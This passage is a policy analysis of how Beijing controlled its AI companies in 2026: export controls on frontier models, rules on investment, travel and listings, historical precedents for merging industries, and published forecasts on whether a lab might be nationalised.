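Manus, which makes AI agents, was founded in China and then moved its global operations to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. The Ministry of Commerce examined the deal, and a security review led by the planning commission (the NDRC) led to its reversal, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Denar.mk's *Кина ја заострува контролата врз инвестициите во странство*, which relays a CNBC report, puts the price at $2 billion and dates the reversal order to April. The case showed other founders that moving a company abroad would not free it from Beijing's control.

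By early July the Commerce Ministry had spent about a month talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about foreign access to China's best models, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* adds that the possible limits covered open and closed models, including unreleased ones, and that one source heard officials suggest making leaks of AI technology an offence under national security law. Nothing had been decided. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026).

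Officials had a plausible security reason for this. The United States had restricted foreign access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find software vulnerabilities by itself. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment argues in The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* that China will also have to accept that some of its models will become dangerous. Beijing had a more self-interested reason too, since foreign competitors can't easily benefit from a restricted model.

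On 16 October, the Commerce and Science Ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of restricted exports. Under the draft, six could not be exported at all and 17 would need a licence, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The Straits Times reports that Beijing added algorithms to the same list in 2020, after Washington tried to force a sale of TikTok's US business by threatening a ban.

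Firms would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model if the model used at least 10²⁶ operations in training, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten. "Core technology" includes source code and training methods as well as weights.

The first condition had no immediate effect. In October, the Chinese models trained with the most compute had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold, according to Epoch AI estimates cited by ChinaTalk. The second already covered four models, including Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and Qwen3.8-Max, and now also covers Kimi K3.1 Pro and MiniMax's M4. A developer could avoid it by building a slightly smaller model. The third is much harder to avoid, because a model could qualify by ranking in the top ten for overall performance, safety, training efficiency or worldwide use, and the draft doesn't specify whose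 rankings count. With rankings as unstable as they were in 2026, officials could probably find one that put almost any leading Chinese model in the top ten.

The draft sets a separate condition for models trained on "important data", meaning data whose leak might endanger national security, the economy or public safety. Such a model could need a licence even if the data never left China. The draft exempts a model if important data makes up no more than 0.1 per cent of its training data and the developer meets several other requirements. A company that gets access to sensitive state records might therefore find it harder to sell the resulting model abroad.

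*商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) reports that, according to the Commerce Ministry, foreigners could keep using a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface without an export licence. Installing the model on a foreign customer's servers would count as an export. Open-source releases would get automatic licences almost as soon as the developer filed, and technology already public would be exempt.

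The government's control over open releases depends largely on whether officials must grant every "automatic" licence. If they must, they learn about a release but can't stop it. If they can delay the licence for a model that worries them, they can veto its release, but only before publication, because nobody can recall published weights. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies not to treat these exemptions as settled until the final rules come out.

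The registration requirement took effect at once. Companies must report transfers of ownership, licences to foreign users and changes of control before they happen, as well as exports already under way. ChinaTalk found no precedent for the requirement in earlier revisions of the list and thinks Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license. *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) cites a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, which reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October. Six days is quick for a Chinese export procedure, but a state-linked account would have been less likely to publicise a firm that was still waiting.

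The licensing rules were not final in early December. The consultation ended on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still describes them as a proposal. The ministry moved faster on robots. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国对部分腿式机器人及相关软件技术实施出口管制* reports final controls on some legged robots and the software that trains the models controlling them.

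### Money, people and listings

The planning commission's new rules on investment abroad took effect on 1 December. Singh reports in *China tightens outbound investment rules to curb technology outflows* that Chinese investors must now report non-sensitive investments made through their overseas companies at least ten working days in advance, whatever the amount. The old threshold was $300 million. The commission can order an investor to stop a prohibited deal or sell what it has bought, according to UA.News' *China tightens control over companies’ overseas investments*. The rules also forbid investors to move restricted technology abroad by sending employees to work there or arranging training outside China.

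Direct limits on travel are less well documented. Denar.mk reports that since April Beijing has restricted trips by technology experts whose departure might threaten national security. It doesn't explain who decides or how many AI researchers are affected. Such limits could be more serious for a laboratory than a rule on model weights, because researchers who can't travel can't easily join a foreign competitor, and potential recruits abroad may hesitate to return if they expect to lose their freedom to leave.

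According to Asia Society, Beijing also wants to approve American investment in some of the leading AI firms and is reluctant to let such firms list abroad. Many start-ups belong to an offshore holding company, which makes it easier for foreigners to buy shares, and the government has made it harder for companies with this structure to list overseas.

StepFun had been dismantling its offshore structure so it could list in Hong Kong. On 24 November, the Party's anti-corruption body announced an investigation of Chen Jining, the Party chief of Shanghai, who had made AI central to the city's economic strategy. StepFun and Infinigence, which supplies computing power, soon suspended their listing plans, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *Chinese AI firms halt IPO plans after Shanghai party chief's downfall*. Both companies had received support from a Shanghai state investment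 company. Reuters did not find that either had done anything wrong.

StepFun had relied on a city government whose leader fell from power, and regulators began re-examining the investments linked to him. Nobody seems to have ordered the firm to stop. A firm can lose its independence this way without any official planning it, so the episode is weak evidence of central direction, though it does show how exposed a start-up is to political change.

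### Why the laboratories reported no pressure

In July, while Reuters and the Financial Times were reporting on possible export controls, laboratory leaders told Alvin Wang Graylin that nobody had pressed them to close their models. To explain the discrepancy, Graylin suggests that the laboratories might not have been told yet, that officials might have disagreed among themselves, or that the restriction might have been narrower than a general move to closed weights.

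The October draft fits the third explanation best. Officials wanted a say over transfers of the most capable technology, but also offered automatic licences to developers who published their technology. A laboratory leader who knew about the talks could still have said truthfully that nobody had asked for closed weights.

The first explanation may be right for smaller laboratories, but it can't be right for the whole industry, because Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu were in the talks. The Commerce Ministry also claims it listened to the main companies before publishing the draft, according to ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). Disagreement among officials is also quite likely, since the options in July included keeping future models in China and the October draft was far milder. However, officials often suggest a harsh option that they don't expect to adopt.

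The leaders may have been careful about what they said, because a Chinese executive talking to a visitor from an American think tank has little to gain from complaining about the government. The draft still gives some reason to believe them, since it is roughly what one would expect if they were telling the truth.

### Forbidding and directing

Nearly all of these powers are powers to forbid. Officials can refuse to register a chatbot, cancel a sale, hold up a listing or stop an engineer from leaving. Special management shares also work mostly through vetoes. None of the 2026 measures dictates what a laboratory trains next or requires it to give weights, staff or methods to a Chinese rival.

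Officials can still steer a firm by vetoing enough of its options. If they block foreign buyers, foreign listings and foreign investors, a founder who needs money has to look for it in China. Manus may be an example. Asia Society mentions a report that Tencent was buying the company for more than Meta had offered. If that is right, blocking the Meta deal helped bring about the Tencent one, which added to the size of one of China's largest AI developers. Officials can also give permission in return for a favour, such as an export licence for a promise to use more Chinese chips, and such a bargain might never be written down.

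The state has more experience of directing research through its own laboratories. MERICS's *China’s AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization* describes how the state-backed Peng Cheng Laboratory arranged partnerships and pooled resources to train large models. In 2021, for instance, Baidu worked with the laboratory on a 260-billion-parameter version of Ernie. This is the closest precedent for a merged project, but Baidu kept developing its own models and competing with other firms. MERICS also doubted that China could easily combine state steering with market-led innovation.

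Cooperation between the big private firms is rarer. Zhang couldn't think of a case in which China's large technology companies had worked together. Ottinger thinks the government prefers it that way. She was discussing what would happen if Beijing copied Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected companies early access to Mythos to find and fix weaknesses in their software. Microsoft could easily take part because it wasn't a serious competitor to Anthropic in building such models. In China, nearly every company that would need access has a model of its own, so the developer would be giving its rivals access to its best work.

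The 2021 order to stop blocking links shows that Beijing can make these rivals open their products to each other, at least when compliance is easy to check. Anyone can test a link by clicking it. An order to share weights would be almost as easy to enforce, because a model is a file that the recipient can run the same day. But most of the leading firms already publish their weights, so such an order would mainly affect closed models such as Qwen4-Max.

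The government would find it much harder to make firms hand over their training methods. These consist of data, code and many small decisions that experienced staff may never have written down. A laboratory could hand over what seemed to be a complete set of documents and still leave out whatever made its model better. To notice the omission, an official would need to understand the work about as well as the people hiding it.

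## Whether Beijing would merge its AI firms

If laboratories can hide their best methods from a merged project, Beijing would need a strong reason to force them into one. The obvious reason would be a belief that AGI is close and will determine which country leads, but there is little evidence that China's leaders believe this.

### Is China racing to AGI?

In the spring of 2025, ChinaTalk ran a debate between two invented characters, a believer who thinks China is racing to AGI and a sceptic who doubts it. In the debate, a government or company counts as believing in AGI only if it expects AI to surpass people at practically all mental work within years rather than decades, which would justify very large investments now.

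The best evidence that Chinese firms are pursuing AGI comes from their founders. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng has said, "Our destination is AGI." Moonshot's Yang Zhilin called AGI the only meaningful thing to work on for the next ten years, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described it as his company's ultimate goal. Wu gave a commercial reason, arguing that wages make up about half of the world's GDP, so AI that could do most human work would create the world's largest industry. Baidu's Robin Li was more sceptical and said that nobody yet knew how to reach that level of intelligence.

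The government's own statements are harder to interpret. In spring 2023 the Politburo called for the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the Chinese term for AGI. But it can also mean general-purpose AI, a system that does several tasks instead of one, and an article in the Party newspaper People's Daily explained it that way a couple of months later. The industry ministry listed AGI alongside humanoid robots and the metaverse in a funding round. The projects it described aimed for data centres with 1,024 GPUs by 2025, about a hundredth the size of the clusters that US companies were building.

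The believer also cited newer evidence. Gao Wen, who once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in February 2025 that AI was moving from "weak" to "strong" and was a strategic prize in the competition between great powers. A month earlier, the Bank of China had promised the AI industry 1 trillion yuan over five years. The sceptic replied that this money would also go to robots, new materials and low-flying aircraft, and that state banks avoid risky research. Liang had met Premier Li Qiang to discuss the government's annual work report, but the finished report promised wide use of large models and AI-enabled phones and did not mention AGI.

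ChinaTalk sided with the sceptic. It noted that Xi had praised mobilisation in the style of the nuclear programme but had not applied the idea to AGI. The sceptic's argument about the government has held up fairly well, since the AI+ targets published later that year are for how widely people use AI and include no date for AGI.

His argument about investors is weaker now than when he made it. In early 2025 none of the major start-ups with outside investors was worth more than $3.3 billion, but by mid-2026 Moonshot and Zhipu were each worth far more. Private investors now seem much more excited about advanced AI, but they have put their money into separate companies. The founders' ambitions also weigh against a merger, because someone who wants to be first to AGI has a strong reason to keep his own laboratory.

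### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi spoke in person at the World AI Conference for the first time on 17 July 2026. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" and wanted every industry to benefit from AI. He also said AI must always remain under human control, and called for new laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans. He didn't mention AGI or a race to build it.

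The passage of Xi's speech most relevant to a merger attracted little attention. In it, he credited China's progress to the market and the government working together, and to "a healthy ecosystem for all entities to thrive in together". This doesn't prove his intentions, since a leader planning a merger would hardly announce it to foreign guests, but nothing in the speech prepared Chinese companies for one.

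The Chinese text of Xi Jinping's World AI Conference speech, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话* (2026), ends by warning that the faster AI advances, the sooner governments must improve their measures against loss of control. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS writes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that this is Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. She is not sure that he means what Western safety researchers mean, because "control" in Chinese AI policy can also refer to politics, cybersecurity or reliance on domestic technology. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expects the speech to lead to more testing before release and stricter rules on what developers can publish. Those measures would give regulators more power without merging the firms.

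Jordan Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk, advised its podcast listeners to be skeptical of the talk of openness. He compared the speech to Xi's 2017 Davos address, which came weeks before China put economic pressure on South Korea. His colleague Irene Zhang thought a speech like this sets a general direction but doesn't tell regulators what to do.

Some of the wording did reach policy. When the Commerce Ministry proposed export controls in October, its spokesperson said they would "prevent misuse and abuse" and keep AI under human control, The Straits Times reported. Xi had used almost exactly these phrases in July, so his support for openness evidently came with a condition that officials could use to justify export controls.

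Xi also quoted a line from *Discourses on Salt and Iron*, the record of a court debate in 81 BC about whether to keep the state monopolies that an earlier emperor had imposed on salt and iron. The court kept most of them. Zhang saw a parallel with AI, but she mistakenly described the two industries as largely private and the state as working out how much to take from them. The quotation is weak evidence of plans to nationalise AI firms, because the line only says that wise people adapt to circumstances and is often quoted in Chinese political speeches.

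### What China did in other industries

The Chinese state has handled important technologies in very different ways.

| Industry | What the state did | Stage of the technology | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons and satellites, 1955 to 1970 | Concentrated its own institutes | Proven abroad, new to China | Atomic bomb in 1964, hydrogen bomb in 1967, satellite in 1970 |
| Trains, 2015 | Merged two state-owned makers | Mature | The world's largest train maker |
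| Chips, from 2014 | Picked a few firms in each part of the industry | Known abroad but changing fast | Real progress, some waste and corruption, still behind |
| Electric cars, from 2009 | Multiplied firms | Young | World leadership and a long price war |
| Solar panels, from the 2000s | Multiplied firms | Proven, with falling costs | Most of the world's production and repeated gluts |

The nuclear and satellite programme is the natural model for a merged AI project. Mao decided to build the bomb in 1955, and from 1962 a special committee under Premier Zhou Enlai could order ministries to supply people, materials and factory time. In 1965 the main weapons institute absorbed a competing group of theorists, including Yu Min, who found a workable design for the hydrogen bomb later that year. But both groups already worked for the state, which had taken over nearly all private industry by the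 end of 1956, so the merger did not require buying out founders or explaining the plan to shareholders.

The train merger corrected an earlier policy. In 2000 the government had split one state company into two, CSR and CNR, to make them compete. They later undercut each other in foreign tenders, including one in Argentina, and the government reunited them as CRRC. The merger took only about five months from the announcement in December 2014, partly because the same state agency owned both parent companies. China's national railway operator also bought most of their trains, so it could easily tell the merged company what it wanted.

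The state chose favourites in the chip industry. The Big Fund has invested since 2014 in companies such as the foundry SMIC and several memory makers, and its third round, in 2024, was worth about $47 billion. SMIC went on to make much more advanced chips than most foreign experts had expected. But Tsinghua Unigroup, a large company the fund had backed, defaulted on its debts in 2020, and investigators detained several of the fund's managers in 2022. Despite this funding, memory chips remain a problem. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that the memory maker CXMT has started making HBM3, a generation of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean suppliers began shipping in 2022, but that only a fifth of its output is usable.

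Electric cars are a better comparison for AI's current stage. Central subsidies and local governments drew hundreds of companies into the industry, and most of them failed. The survivors include BYD, a private company that became the world's largest maker of electric cars. The government has complained for years about having too many car makers, but has found it hard to merge even the ones it owns. In early 2025 the parents of two state-owned car makers, Changan and Dongfeng, disclosed restructuring plans that many investors took to mean a merger. By June the government had decided to make Changan's parent a separate central state company instead.

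Local governments similarly supported their own solar panel manufacturers through several gluts. Late in 2025, the makers of polysilicon, the raw material for most panels, set up a joint company to buy and close surplus factories. The market regulator soon warned them not to fix output or prices together. Beijing wanted fewer factories but was wary of letting the companies organise the cuts themselves.

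### How much AI resembles them

China's bomb designers knew from 1945 that such a device would work, and its train makers could learn from foreign trains. AI developers don't agree on what to build next, so a merged project could commit all its resources to the wrong idea. That risk is smaller while Chinese laboratories are behind, because they can see from each new US model what is possible. A merger would therefore suit China better as a follower than as a leader, since it would need competing ideas more if it caught up.

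AI has millions of buyers, many of them abroad, whereas bombs and trains each had one main buyer in China. A ministry can't decide for all those buyers whether a model is good. The natural customers for software that breaks into foreign networks would be the army and the security services, so a secret state project to build cyber weapons is much easier to imagine than one that replaces Alibaba's and Moonshot's ordinary products.

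Train design changes slowly enough that two engineering departments can spend a year reorganising without falling far behind. Language models change much faster, so a merger that stopped AI work for half a year would set China back more than the merger that created the train maker CRRC did.

In the 1960s, a Chinese nuclear physicist had no private employer to join and little chance of going abroad. An AI researcher today can join a competitor, start a company or, unless the government takes away her passport, move to another country. Travel limits can keep researchers in China but can't bring back those already abroad, and the nuclear programme depended heavily on scientists who returned voluntarily from the United States and Europe.

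The state still consolidates, as with the new National Data Group, but mostly what it already owns. Officials have let newcomers into AI development. Osawa, in *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*, describes three big companies from other parts of the technology industry that have started to build their own models, and likens them to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash. If Beijing wanted a merger soon, it could easily start by discouraging new entrants, which it doesn't seem to have done.

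### A US state project

The leadership could still change its mind, perhaps in response to a US government project. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. If Washington combined its leading laboratories, each Chinese firm would face a competitor with many times its compute. Officials in Beijing who favoured a merger could then cite the American one as a precedent.

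But China responded differently to a similar situation in 1986. Four senior scientists, some of them veterans of the nuclear programme, urged Deng Xiaoping to answer Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme and Europe's high-technology plans. Deng quickly approved what became the 863 Program, a national effort that spread research money across seven fields, from biotechnology to lasers, instead of concentrating it on a single project or product.

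In November 2025, the Trump administration launched the Genesis Mission to link the computers and data of US national laboratories for AI research, and compared its ambition to the Manhattan Project. The mission left the US AI companies separate, and Beijing didn't respond by merging its own. A merger of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be a much bigger shock, so this is only modest evidence that Beijing would keep its firms separate in that case.

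Each side also risks reacting to a project the other doesn't have. Qian argues that many American beliefs about China's AI advantages come from mistaking ambitions for achievements. If Washington started a national project because of such a mistake, Beijing might respond by starting the project Washington had feared.

### A model that can hack

China's security services might want to take over an AI lab if it built a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos. Matt Sheehan discussed this possibility in *China's Mythos Moment*, a July 2026 episode of the ChinaTalk podcast, using DeepSeek and Zhipu as examples. He said a takeover was "not entirely out of the question", but thought it unlikely and a bad idea because the security services can't train models as well as the companies can.

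Sheehan thinks regulators would more likely add cybersecurity tests to the registration process. For a very capable model, they would give access first to the government, then to state-owned companies and large private ones, and then to everyone. He sees early signs of this, since the internet regulator had just made MiniMax add safeguards against malicious code.

Companies have also started to limit their own models. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot weakened the offensive cyber skills of their autumn releases. Before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, Zhipu reviewed the model's security and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems. If firms keep doing this, officials have less reason to take a model away from them. But a firm that weakens a model before release must have a stronger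 version, which the security services could ask for.

A serious incident could overturn these arrangements. CrowdStrike, a US security company, said in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Schneider imagines the leadership learning from a memo that a separatist group has used a Chinese open-weight model to steal and publish Party documents. Such an attack would probably end open release of the best models. It is less clear why it would lead to a merger, since officials could order every firm to keep its weights private.

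Zhang takes the idea of a takeover more seriously than her colleagues, but one of her arguments counts against a full merger. She says Beijing could take one laboratory's best model out of public use because China has so many others. If Moonshot's next model went to the government, Zhipu, Alibaba or ByteDance would eventually reach the same level and sell theirs to the world. The plan works only if those firms stay in business and keep competing.

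### A wider gap with the United States

In AI 2027, China merges its AI firms because it is losing to the US. The gap seems to be growing. Tom's Hardware reported in November that Chinese models could fall about nine months behind US ones, up from three to six months in September. The US rule on overseas data centres is one cause, and its effect may grow because some foreign operators that already supply Chinese companies need US permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

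The chip shortage could make a merger easier by weakening the firms that would otherwise resist it. Hindustan Times reports that DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu are not profitable and have to keep releasing models to raise money. A founder who can no longer get chips might welcome a state project that has them. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are stronger because they have stockpiles of Nvidia chips and get priority for the best Chinese ones. Without a state project, the more likely result is that these three buy the start-ups or hire their staff, which would leave several competitors.

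China's last response to falling behind also suggests the opposite of what AI 2027 predicts. Sheehan told ChinaTalk that the government cracks down on technology companies when it feels confident and gives them more freedom when it needs them. It cracked down in 2020 and gave them more freedom after ChatGPT appeared. On this view, DeepSeek's success made a takeover slightly more likely, and falling further behind would make one less likely. These are only two cases, though, and neither involved a shortage that a merger could relieve.

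The effect of a gap also depends on what the United States does with its lead. Zhang thinks Beijing would stay calm if better US models didn't produce a much stronger economy or new weapons. If they did, she expects Beijing to let Chinese firms release models faster, with fewer checks. Lily Ottinger agrees that a large US lead would favour quick release. Neither expects a merger as a result.

Whether Beijing would merge its AI firms depends largely on whether Chinese chips are good enough for AI training. Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 will be critical for finding out whether domestic systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. If they can, several firms could keep competing, but if they fail badly, Beijing might want to pool its remaining Nvidia chips.

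### War over Taiwan

A war over Taiwan would remove many of the usual objections to a merger. Chinese firms would probably lose their foreign customers and the compute they rent abroad, so they would have less independence to protect. The government could also claim emergency powers. China's National Defence Mobilisation Law, in force since 2010, already lets it requisition civilian property and services. The government might prepare in secret before a war, since openly seizing the country's chips would cause alarm.

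An army at war, however, would need AI that worked immediately. It would use existing models to translate messages, search satellite images and plan supplies, and would have to divide the chips among these jobs. A new frontier model might take a year to develop, and a single huge data centre would be an easy target for missiles or sabotage. The government could take over compute for the war without asking Alibaba's researchers to work with Moonshot's.

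War would also damage the United States' supply of chips. Nvidia relies on TSMC, whose most advanced factories are mostly in Taiwan and would probably stop production. The United States would keep its large stock of existing chips but would struggle to add to it. China might then have less reason than today to fear being left behind. No war has been fought between countries that depend on AI, so any forecast of what Beijing would do is mostly guesswork.

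### The odds people have given

The best-explained probability estimates cover something smaller than a merger of the whole industry. In July 2026, four ChinaTalk contributors considered what Beijing would do once a Chinese lab had a model as capable as Mythos. They published their estimates in *China's Mythos Moment*, a ChinaTalk article that shares its title with the podcast.

| | Release with little interference | Government and key companies get it first | State keeps the model for itself |
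|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan Schneider | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib Zakaria | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily Ottinger | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene Zhang | 30% | 25% | 45% |

On the podcast that followed, Schneider said that he, Ottinger and Zakaria had each given the last outcome 15 per cent, but that figure is the average of their three estimates. Including Zhang's estimate raises the average to 22.5 per cent.

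These probabilities apply only if a Chinese laboratory builds such a model, which may not have happened yet. A forecast mentioned on the podcast put the date at February 2027, and in November Tom's Hardware still found Chinese models disappointing at cybersecurity. Schneider was thinking about the next two years, but the others gave no deadline.

The last column describes partial nationalisation of one laboratory. In ChinaTalk's fictional scenario, the government keeps the full version of Zhipu's new model and the public gets a weakened one. Zhipu develops further models for the state, using researchers who have handed in their passports. The government also persuades other developers to give Zhipu a good part of their compute, but they still train their own models, and Zhipu still sells products to the public. Zhipu in this scenario is closer to a favoured national champion with a secret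 department than to DeepCent.

Schneider gave a merger a low probability because he thinks Xi learned from the crackdown on technology companies that the state can't produce breakthroughs alone. Ottinger made a similar argument based on the quality of the private firms' models. Zhang gave a higher estimate because of China's history of secrecy. The government hid much of the nuclear programme for years, and in the 1960s it built whole industrial cities in remote regions to protect them from attack. An AI model would be easier to hide than a factory. But Zhang admits that a secret project would have trouble finding staff, because China's best AI researchers are few, know one another and often have ties abroad.

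The only published odds on AI 2027's own forecast come from Manifold, a prediction site where people bet play money. On 7 March 2026, Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* gave a 9 per cent chance that the Party would nationalise AI research by the end of the year, down from 13 per cent in October 2025. Few people traded, and the market's creator never explained what would count as nationalisation, so some bettors may have imagined a single state project and others a government stake in one firm.

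Another small market, Manifold's *CCP AGI‑Pilled by 2027?*, covers whether the Party leadership will be convinced of AGI's importance before 2027. It resolves "yes" only if there is strong evidence for at least three of five signs, such as an official AGI goal with a rough date. In December 2025 traders put the probability at 40 per cent. This is higher than the 9 to 13 per cent for nationalisation, as one would expect if believing in AGI were only one step towards taking over the firms, but with so few traders the exact figures mean little.

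None of these forecasts gives a probability for a merger of all the leading firms. A merger that followed a Mythos-level model would have to be less likely than the state keeping that model, since officials would have to take the same step and then several harder ones. It would also be much harder to hide. The government could keep one laboratory's best model secret for months while the company went on selling weaker ones, but if it merged six firms, customers would notice that five had stopped releasing new models.
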